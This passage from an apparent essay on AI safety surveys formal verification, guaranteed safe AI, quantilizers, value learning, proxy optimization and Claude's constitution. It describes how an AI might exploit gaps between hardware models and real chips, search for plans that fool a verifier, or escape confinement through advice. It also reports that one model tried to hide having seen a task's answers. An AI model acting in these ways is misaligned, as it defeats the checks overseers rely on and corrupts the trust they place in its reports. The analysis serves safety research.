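Corrigibility depends on an AI's disposition. Developers can also look for limits that hold whatever the AI is disposed to do, such as the bank's $200 limit on the ticket-booking agent's card. Formal verification is a way to prove that such limits hold, and its advocates hope to use it for limits on much more than spending.

### A limit on an insulin pump

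Suppose an AI decides how much insulin a patient needs each day and asks a pump to deliver it. A short program stands between the AI and the pump:

1. Start the day's total at 0.
2. Wait for the AI to request a dose.
3. If the total plus the dose is at most 40 units, tell the pump to deliver the dose and add it to the total. Otherwise, refuse.
4. Go back to step 2.

An engineer can prove that the total never exceeds 40. It starts at 0, and only step 3 changes it, after checking that the new total will be at most 40. So if the total is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterward, however many requests the AI makes. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI reasons, so it would still hold if a more capable AI replaced this one.

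The patient still isn't safe. Suppose the AI requests a dose of −30 units, which passes the check. The pump can't take insulin back out, so it does nothing, but the program lowers the total to −30. The AI can now deliver 70 units. The engineer's theorem is still true because the total has never exceeded 40. However, the total no longer matches the insulin in the patient's body. If she had tried to prove that the pump never delivers more than 40 units, the proof would have failed at step 3 and she would have found the mistake.

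Even after she fixes it, 40 units at once could kill someone who hasn't eaten, and the AI could still deliver no insulin at all. She doesn't have to predict what the AI will request, but she must know what the numbers in the program stand for and which outcomes to rule out.

### Walls around a program nobody trusts

An operating system's kernel, the part that controls memory, files and devices, does a similar job on a larger scale. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified a small Unix-style kernel called xv6, proving that no program a user runs can corrupt the kernel's memory. An AI agent could write and run any program on this system, and nobody would have to read the program to know that the kernel's memory was intact.

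The proof also covers a sandbox for untrusted programs. A program inside it can't modify files unless they were already open when it started, but it can print anything on the screen. The theorem therefore wouldn't prevent the kind of escape Vinge imagined, in which a prisoner gets free by giving his masters helpful advice. It also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. And it doesn't guarantee that the system will ever do anything, so a kernel that froze as soon as it started would satisfy it.

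Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the kernel as it runs on a mathematical model of a computer. For the processor, they used a description adopted by the organization that maintains the RISC-V standard, and they found a bug in that description. If a model of a machine built to a written standard contains errors, models of things that nobody designed will probably contain more.

Real chips also do things that their descriptions leave out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits in neighboring rows flip. This lets a program change memory it has no permission to access, just by reading its own. A more capable AI would be better at finding gaps like this between a chip's description and its actual behavior.

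### How cheap proof has become

Proofs about software used to take too much work for most projects. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified the 6,657 lines of xv6 in 102 days with the help of AI agents. Their proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of code, compared with 23 for seL4.

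Nobody has to read the lines of a formal proof, because a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, even if they could never have found or followed it themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a computer-checked proof of the theorem, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days.

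The following month, Anthropic and a company called Theorem applied Claude to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for common jobs. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of inputs to find one that makes it crash. A fuzz test can run for years without trying the input that triggers a bug.

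EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for 239 test programs, Claude proved that every input under 64 megabytes lets the program finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also fixed some bugs.

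The theorems cover only how those test programs use the libraries, on a model of a RISC-V computer that does one thing at a time. A library could decode every image wrongly and still satisfy its theorem, unless the test checked the result. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof for more common hardware. It covers a whole program running under Linux on an x86 processor, the type in most servers.

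Claude proved these things about other software, but nobody can yet prove anything similar about Claude's own conduct. One reason is that "does not crash" has an exact definition, while nobody has defined "does not deceive people" in a way a proof checker could use. Programmers also write a library as separate functions with known purposes, so a proof can deal with one function at a time, but a language model's weights don't divide up as neatly. Whether an AI's email does harm also depends on who reads it, and analyzing the AI's code can't establish who that will be.

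The physicist Max Tegmark describes a possible way around the second problem in a talk, *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a neural network to add numbers, used an automated tool to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition. It applies to the extracted code, so a developer would have to run that code instead of the network to get the guarantee.

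For now, proofs that take little work to produce are more useful for verifying the computers that confine an AI than for verifying the AI itself. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends verifying this infrastructure because agents may look for flaws in the systems they run on, but acknowledges that verification can't eliminate every risk. A new model makes tests of the old model's behavior out of date, but a proof about the infrastructure still holds as long as the new model can't affect anything the proof left out.

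### World model, specification and verifier

Researchers would like similar guarantees for what an AI does to the world outside the computer. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what people are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
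- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. If it can't prove this outright, it may instead prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

For the insulin pump, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change the patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar in the next four hours stay below one in a million. The AI would propose a dose, and the pump would deliver it only if the verifier confirmed that the dose met the specification.

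To verify the doses chosen by an AI that runs an insulin pump, developers need a world model that predicts how a patient would respond to any dose the AI might propose, including ones no doctor would order. They also have to list the effects they want to prevent. They don't need to know how the AI was trained or why it chose a dose. This approach suits an insulin pump because physiologists understand blood sugar much better than anyone understands a large neural network. It is less suited to an AI that advises governments, because the world model then has to cover how people and institutions react.

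Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as versatile as a person. They suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviors and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. The pump's designers, for example, would allow only doses that are safe whatever the patient eats, so they wouldn't need to predict the patient's lunch. A wider set leaves the designers less to predict, but it also limits what the AI can do. If the patient might skip every meal and run a marathon, hardly any dose is safe. Likewise, almost any message to a million people could lead one of them to do something harmful.

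The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if its chance of failing at each step is at most ε, a guarantee covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes takes 288 steps a day. If ε is one in 1,000, the minimum probability that the guarantee holds is about 75% for a day and 13% for a week.

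Writing the specification gets harder as an AI's work becomes more varied. Engineers routinely write one for a robot that must avoid collisions. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful avoids the need for such a model, but checking this requires finding out what the chatbot believes.

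AI can help write specifications, but a proof checker can't check whether a specification means what people intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal requirements usually had the right grammar but often the wrong meaning. It also found that the only method in commercial use was monitoring an agent while it runs, which guarantees only the next step or the next few. In one study of agents that handled transactions, blocking most of their unsafe actions didn't reliably make tasks end safely. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's order and then be blocked from issuing the refund.

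The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded this approach since 2024. Its program originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified "gatekeepers." In May 2026, Ammann, the program's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The program moved £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so the program is also funding ways to help people examine them. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, agree in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modeling.

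### Whether guarantees can reach the physical world

Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a more ambitious case in 2023, in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls provable safety the only path to controllable AGI. They wanted, for example, DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, thinks that people will not get such guarantees in the near future. The case for them needs at least four premises:

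1. No agent, however intelligent, can do what a proof shows to be impossible.
2. People can model the relevant parts of the world precisely enough to prove things about them.
3. They can measure those parts accurately enough to apply the models.
4. AI will speed up this work before the danger arrives.

Dickson disputes the first premise because proofs are about systems of symbols, whereas AI acts in the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. This ruled out certain flaws in the program, but not a broken transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. The premise still holds, because an agent can't make a theorem false however clever it is, though it can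 do harm in ways the theorem doesn't cover.

On the second premise, Dickson argues that to prove a new virus harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells, which are more complicated. A reader of his essay objected that the proposal was much narrower than that. A synthesizer can refuse to make certain pathogens by comparing each order with a list, which requires no model of the body.

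I think engineers could prove what the reader says they could, but Dickson is right about how much it would help. The list protects people only against the pathogens on it. One of the main reasons to want such a guarantee is that an AI might invent a new pathogen, and people would then have to predict what its sequence does to a body.

The third premise has a similar problem. Dickson points out that Google's researchers took years to map one-millionth of a human brain, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even with a perfect knowledge of physics, no one could determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They propose to estimate such facts from data and leave a margin for error.

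Dickson replies that this produces estimates, which interest him much less than guarantees. But estimates can be very valuable, even without proof that a failure will never happen. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is less reassuring for AI, because an AI, unlike a bridge, can find errors in the model used to check it. If it tries thousands of plans until the verifier accepts one, that plan may have passed only because the world model is wrong about it. The model's error rate on ordinary plans would then be a poor guide to the risk.

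On the fourth premise, Dickson doubted that AI would greatly improve the models behind such proofs before it was too late. AI has since made the proofs themselves much easier to produce, so the effort they require no longer explains why so few engineers use them. But it has not yet produced models of bodies and societies, and he considered the lack of such models the main obstacle.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more broadly that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could exist only inside the AI, in a form people can't read. If people ask the AI to write the model down, they have to trust its answer.

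A mistake in the world model or the specification also gives no warning, since the proof remains valid. Ammann's program includes tools that compare real events with the model's predictions and alert people when the two differ. For the insulin pump, this could catch an error while a doctor can still treat the patient. The alert would come too late if a single action had already done permanent harm.

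### Quantilizers

Developers could keep an AI's actions close to those that people already trust, instead of modeling harm. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantilizer to do this. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

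Suppose developers ask an AI to reduce deaths from cancer. An agent that maximized its score might find that spreading another deadly disease works, since people who die of that disease don't die of cancer. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the best 1% of what medical researchers might do, and medical researchers would almost never spread a deadly disease.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be the harm it does, which is never negative. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides the probability of each by q to make them add up to 1. The other actions drop to zero. The quantilizer's probability p(a) is therefore never more than γ(a)/q, and

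expected harm = sum of p(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of γ(a) × c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, however badly the developers chose the goal and even if they don't know which actions are harmful. If they can't rule out any single action as the harmful one, a method keeps this guarantee only if it never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. Among such methods, choosing from the best fraction q of actions does best on the developers' goal.

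Suppose a trusted person's action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times as high, or one in 10,000. Over 10,000 actions, these limits add up to 1, so the theorem no longer limits the chance of a disaster. The trusted person's risk over the same number of actions would be at most 1%.

The risk can grow much more when harm takes a combination of actions. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which a person takes once in 1,000 times. The probability that a person does all three is one in a billion. A quantilizer that chooses each action separately from the best 1% may make each one 100 times as likely, so that it takes each once in ten times and all three once in 1,000. The disaster is then a million times as likely. A developer could limit the increase to a factor of 100 by having the quantilizer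 choose once among complete plans, but a plan in the best 1% overall is usually much less effective than one made of steps that were each in the best 1%.

The guarantee also gets weaker as the AI has to do more remarkable things. For a quantilizer to have a good chance of finding an idea that people would come up with once in a billion attempts, q must be around one in a billion. A base risk of one in a million then gives no useful limit on the quantilizer's risk. Quantilizers are better suited to doing ordinary work well than to anything far beyond human ability.

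Developers who use a quantilizer don't have to predict its choices, but they do have to know how often the trusted actions lead to disaster. Directly confirming a rate of one in a million would take millions of examples. If they use a language model to imitate people, the model's rare mistakes also count toward the risk, and dividing by q magnifies the whole risk.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

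The Scientist AI proposal aims to provide the harm forecasts that guaranteed safe AI needs without creating another agent that people have to trust. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the group behind it, also contributed to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Its answers should approach the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by combining prior beliefs with all the data.

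Ordinary language models learn to imitate what people write, including their lies and ambitions. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would label most of the training data as claims. If a company writes that its drug is safe, the data would record that the company made this claim. "The drug is safe" would be a separate statement, and the predictor would estimate its probability from all the evidence. Users could then ask the predictor how likely a statement is to be true, instead of what someone would say.

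Training must also be "consequence-invariant," which means it never rewards the predictor for what its predictions bring about. For example, a stock forecaster rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts might learn to publish forecasts that come true because they move the market. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on a fixed set of data, so influencing the world could not improve its score. This requirement rules out the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to make agents more capable.

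Their theorem limits the chance that training will nevertheless produce a dangerous predictor. By "dangerous" they mean one that would be too likely to cause a given harm even behind a guardrail, a check that withholds an output if the predicted risk is too high. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they fit the training objective, and prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

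R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple, but it is hard to know that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. If a plot succeeded only when the predictor underestimated the danger in 20 separate answers, and each error had an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10^20. But one misunderstanding, such as a false belief about a whole class of chemicals, could cause all 20 errors together. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small because nothing in training directly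 favors dangerous predictors. However, the theorem assumes a limit on C, and nobody has measured C for a real system.

The theorem does not cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or harm from people who misuse the predictor. It also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would expect from the data, which may differ from what happens. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards is a separate question. This question matters most for a successor that creates situations with no precedent in the data. The researchers have also specified what the labeling of claims must achieve, but they do not have a finished method for doing it.

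A predictor without goals can still become part of a system that pursues them. Someone could write a program that generates plans, uses the predictor to estimate what each would accomplish, and carries out the best one. Bengio and colleagues exclude such agents from their guarantee, though they hope the predictor can make the agents safer by checking for harm.

Suppose the program generates a million plans, of which 100 would be disastrous, and the guardrail catches 99 of those. If the program picked at random from the plans that passed, the chance of disaster would be about one in a million. But if the program expects the missed disastrous plan to work best, it will pick that plan every time, even though the predictor has no goal. Choosing at random from the 1% of passing plans that the program rates highest, as a quantilizer would, reduces the risk to at most about one in 10,000, but the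 program would then usually use a plan that it expects to work less well.

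## Value learning when situations cannot be foreseen

Quantilizers and guardrails make an AI safer by narrowing what it can do, which also makes it less useful. In value learning, developers instead leave the AI free to act and try to give it the right values. Parents do something similar when they name a guardian in their will. They can't foresee whether their daughter will need surgery or want to leave school at 16, so they choose someone who cares about her and leave the decisions to that person.

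The parents still need to know that the guardian wants what is good for the girl, will recognize it in situations where they have never seen her act, and will go on caring for years. Developers likewise need to know that an AI has learned the right aim, that the aim extends to situations unlike its training, and that it will persist through further learning and training. If a single lapse could be irreversible, these claims are property predictions.

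According to *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, developers who stop predicting an AI's actions and rely on its goal also give up control, because the goal determines whatever the AI does. They must know the goal more precisely as the AI becomes more capable, because a stronger optimizer is more likely to reach the states where a slightly wrong goal leads to bad results.

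### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, one kind of value learning, a program infers what a person wants by observing her behavior and assuming that she acts in close to the best way to get it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out two flaws in this approach. A robot that adopted a person's goals would want coffee for itself in the morning, instead of wanting to make it for her. And someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

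They propose a game in which the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn:

1. The human knows her own values, which the model represents by a parameter θ. The robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ.
2. On each turn, both see the state of the world and choose an action.
3. Each sees what the other did, and the robot revises its probabilities.
4. Both get the same payoff, which depends on θ, so the robot does well only if the human does.

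In one example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot infers that she prefers staples, but can't tell that the preference is slight, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this example to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects an expert demonstration.

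This robot can learn only values that its designers allowed for, like the AI that asks about people's favorite color but never doubts that they want paperclips. No demonstration could teach it that the human would rather have a quiet office. The model also keeps θ fixed, but people's values change, sometimes because of what an AI shows them.

The robot must also know how the human's actions reflect her values. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve these games that doesn't require her to be perfectly rational. But the robot still needs an accurate account of how she departs from rationality, and it is hard to see how it would get one.

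### Why behavior alone does not reveal values

A robot cannot learn what a person wants from her behavior alone, however long it watches. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the product of two hidden parts. The reward function is what the person wants, and the planner is what turns those wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes.

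Suppose a man bets on horses every Saturday and loses money. He may want to be rich but be bad at judging odds. He may enjoy the races and regard his losses as what he pays for the entertainment. Or he may want to be poor and be good at picking losing bets. All three explanations can predict exactly the same bets, so an AI that could foresee everything he will ever do still couldn't tell which is right.

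Any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner could produce the observed behavior whatever the reward function is.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Three absurd explanations are hardly longer than a bare description of the behavior: that the person always does exactly what she wants at that moment, that she always does what she wants least, and that she wants nothing and simply behaves this way. A sensible explanation has to identify which of her actions are mistakes, and that takes extra length. For every sensible explanation, there is also one of about the same length in which she wants the opposite and plans backward. (These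 results assume a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has a settled definition of that.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs some "normative assumptions" that it can't get from observation alone, not that value learning is hopeless. One such assumption might be that a man who says he regrets a bet made a mistake in placing it. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

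A language model trained on what people write about regret, temptation and bad advice has presumably picked up many of these assumptions. The theorem is therefore a weaker objection to current models than to a robot that only watches people move around. But the assumptions people share are mostly about familiar situations. If an AI invented a drug that removed grief, some people would call refusing it irrational and others would say the same of taking it. The AI would have no shared assumption it could use to decide which group was mistaken.

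### Indirect normativity

Designers could respond to such disagreements by giving an AI a procedure for finding the right values instead of the values themselves. Bostrom calls this indirect normativity in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Similarly, a contract can name an arbitrator instead of trying to settle every possible dispute in advance.

The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky described in 2004. Roughly, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on those wishes where they agree.

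The main attraction of having an AI extrapolate people's values is that this doesn't make their present mistakes permanent. If the citizens of ancient Athens had given an AI their values directly, it might still be defending slavery. An AI that extrapolated their values would have had some chance of discovering that they would have rejected slavery if they had understood more. Its designers would not have had to foresee that change, or any of the situations the AI later faced.

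One objection is that the extrapolated wishes may not agree. Two people who learn the same facts in a different order may end up with different convictions, and somebody must first decide whose wishes count. If the AI acts only where wishes agree, it avoids imposing one group's values on another, but it may be allowed to do little.

The procedure also depends on its designers' value judgments. They would have to distinguish a person who has thought more carefully from one who has been misled by clever arguments. If they get this distinction wrong, the AI will extrapolate the wrong values.

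The most important objection for foresight is that nobody could check the AI's answer. If the AI reported that people would, on reflection, want to stop having children, this might be a moral discovery or an error in the calculation, and it would shock people today either way. Developers would have to know beforehand that the AI had learned the right procedure and would follow it, which is hardly easier than knowing that it had learned the right values. Yudkowsky himself does not recommend coherent extrapolated volition as the goal of the first very capable AI.

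### When a proxy comes apart from value

Today developers train AIs on proxies, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. A proxy that is a good guide at first can become a very bad one later.

Suppose an AI tutor divides a pupil's ten weekly hours of study between math (x) and reading (y). The true value of a schedule is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of a subject is worth less than the one before. The developers measure only math:

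| Hours of math (proxy) | Hours of reading | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

The proxy and the true value both rise as math increases from two hours to five. Developers who tested a weak tutor over that range would conclude that the proxy works. A stronger tutor with the same goal would go on to nearly eliminate reading.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general version. In their model, people care about several features of the world, more of each is better, and limited resources force trade-offs. The AI's proxy objective includes only some of these features. If the AI settles on a state that maximizes its proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the AI could reduce it further to increase a feature the proxy includes.

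This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level, however low:

- For every level of true value, the states that are possible and at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
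- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

The tutoring example meets both conditions if each subject is measured by the logarithm of its hours, which can fall without limit.

The philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The first is that the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted feature can fall very low. Suppose the pupil must spend at least one hour on each subject and starts with only two hours of each. Maximizing math gives her nine hours of math and one of reading, which raises true value from 1.39 to 2.20. The second objection is that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can fail under such measures too.

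He suggests a more plausible condition: some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they were. The condition holds for a pupil who starts with five hours of each subject, because the best schedule with only one hour of reading is worth 2.20. But developers can't use this result to decide when to stop optimizing, because it covers only the end point and not how soon the proxy starts to do harm.

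### Almost the right values

A proxy can fail even if it includes everything people care about. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an AI with catastrophic values could pass a check that its values are similar to human values. In their scenario, researchers run this check, then let the AI optimize the world with ever greater power.

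In one version, the AI cares about every attribute that people care about but may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues assume that the attributes can vary only within limits. A state is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that an AI can pass the check and still drive true value to a level η or below if and only if some efficient state is worth η or less. Every way of dividing the pupil's full ten hours is efficient, including 9.9 hours of math and 0.1 of reading. A tutor that maximized 99 ln x + ln y, where x is hours of math and y is hours of reading, would choose that schedule even though its objective gives reading some value.

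In another version, the researchers compare the AI's values with human values at randomly sampled states of the world. The AI passes if the probability that the two differ by more than a tolerance α is less than β. If the world and both sets of values vary continuously within fixed limits, a catastrophic AI can pass however small α and β are. It could agree with people almost everywhere but give its highest score to the state they consider worst. A powerful optimizer would try to bring about that state, which random checks would almost never find.

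These theorems prove that catastrophic values can pass such checks, but they don't show that training is likely to produce those values. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the values they constructed for the continuous case rather unnatural. Small errors in values can also do little harm. A tutor that maximized 6 ln x + 4 ln y would choose six hours of math and four of reading, worth 3.18, which is only slightly less than the best possible 3.22.

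Small errors can still do serious harm, however. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyzes an agent that must pass through an intermediate step to reach its goal. If the proxy gives even a small reward for that step, the agent may earn the most proxy reward by staying there, much as a charity might keep raising money without ever spending it on anyone.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much designers would have to tell a very capable AI about their preferences before its goal would be safe. They consider fixed goals that judge only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The minimum amount of information is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of alternatives needed in case the first choices are unattainable.

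Suppose one outcome in a million is acceptable and any particular outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. Identifying an acceptable outcome then takes about 20 bits, and the theorem's minimum is at most about 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes, which is much less data than developers already use to train a model. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that designers might need millions or billions of alternatives, though nobody has measured either number.

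Their theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good tells the AI nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the AI still can't learn about one group from another. People routinely generalize in this way, so someone who knows why floods are bad doesn't need to be taught separately that earthquakes are bad. If an AI can do the same, it needs much less information than the theorem implies, but its developers must then know that it generalizes correctly.

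The remedies in these papers mostly require something besides value learning. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining if they regularly replace the proxy with one that covers what matters most at the time. This works only if the AI does not waste resources, interfere with the replacement, or change the world faster than people can react. Marklund and colleagues prove that an AI with limited capabilities can do some good even with a crude proxy. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers. Developers who know an AI's values only approximately therefore still need a way to correct it or to limit how hard it optimizes.

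### Claude's constitution

Anthropic tries to give its Claude models good values partly by describing those values in writing. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its general-access models to have, and the company uses the document in training. Joe Carlsmith, one of the two lead authors, also wrote about "generalization without room for mistakes."

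The constitution generally favors good judgment over strict rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules make an AI more predictable and harder to manipulate, and make violations easier to spot. But the people who write rules often fail to foresee a situation, and an AI that follows the rules anyway can do harm. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced professional whom an employer trusts to use judgment rather than follow a checklist.

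Their other reason is that they believe training on even a narrow behavior can generalize, affecting Claude's whole idea of what it is. For example, if developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses emotions, even when this wouldn't help, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. It might then act that way in conversations about other subjects.

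Anthropic is therefore giving up some ability to predict Claude's actions in the hope that its values will work in situations nobody foresaw. But the constitution also includes "hard constraints," things Claude should never do, such as giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). When it announced the constitution, Anthropic explained that it uses such rules for some especially high-stakes behaviors because they make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test.

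The constitution also puts human oversight above Claude's own ethics when the two conflict. Askell and colleagues say that training is still far from perfect, so any version of Claude might have harmful values or mistaken views without knowing it. They want Claude not to undermine legitimate oversight even if it is confident that it is right. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot defers only while it is unsure. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's main reason for these safeguards, which is that it worries its attempt to give Claude good enough values will fail.

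Developers want good values to survive further training and attempts to talk the AI out of them, but they also want to be able to change bad ones. Since they can't be sure which kind they have produced, Anthropic wants acceptance of correction to be the most persistent part of Claude's character. If that acceptance fails to generalize to new situations, however, Claude's other good values may not make up for it.

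There is mixed evidence that trained character extends to new situations. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general, supports the belief that small lessons spread widely, but it also shows that they can spread in ways nobody intended. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test, even after a teammate had gotten away with cheating. One would hope for this from a model with honest values, but Vaid did not compare it with a version trained without the constitution, so the result can't show what made it honest. Claude Mythos, however, tried to hide that it had seen a task's answers. Askell and colleagues themselves warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

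*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests a more direct test. Developers would train a model on some of their requirements, then see whether it also meets the others. For example, they might train it to be honest with customers and colleagues, then check whether it respects people's privacy, which the training did not cover. Success on many untrained requirements would be better evidence of good values than success on new examples of a trained one. The test still covers only requirements that somebody has thought of, and more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between those requirements and what people want.

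A model might also pass because it recognizes what the testers are looking for. Carlsmith thinks that ruling out such faking would make it much easier to predict how an AI will behave in dangerous situations. Its values might still fail there for other reasons, but the AI would not be trying to hide them, and developers could study similar changes of situation in safe tests.

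## Vingean reflection and trust in a successor's reasoning

An AI that designs its own successor has the same difficulty as human developers. If the successor is better at its job, the AI can't list in advance what the successor will do, but still has to decide whether to build it. The first AI's good values will make little difference if it builds a successor that lacks them.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about whether to trust an agent without being able to predict its specific actions. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an AI could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that the problem also arises within a single agent. A chess program that decides to think for another minute can't predict what it will think, but it has to expect the extra thinking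 to help it win.

### Approving actions that nobody can list

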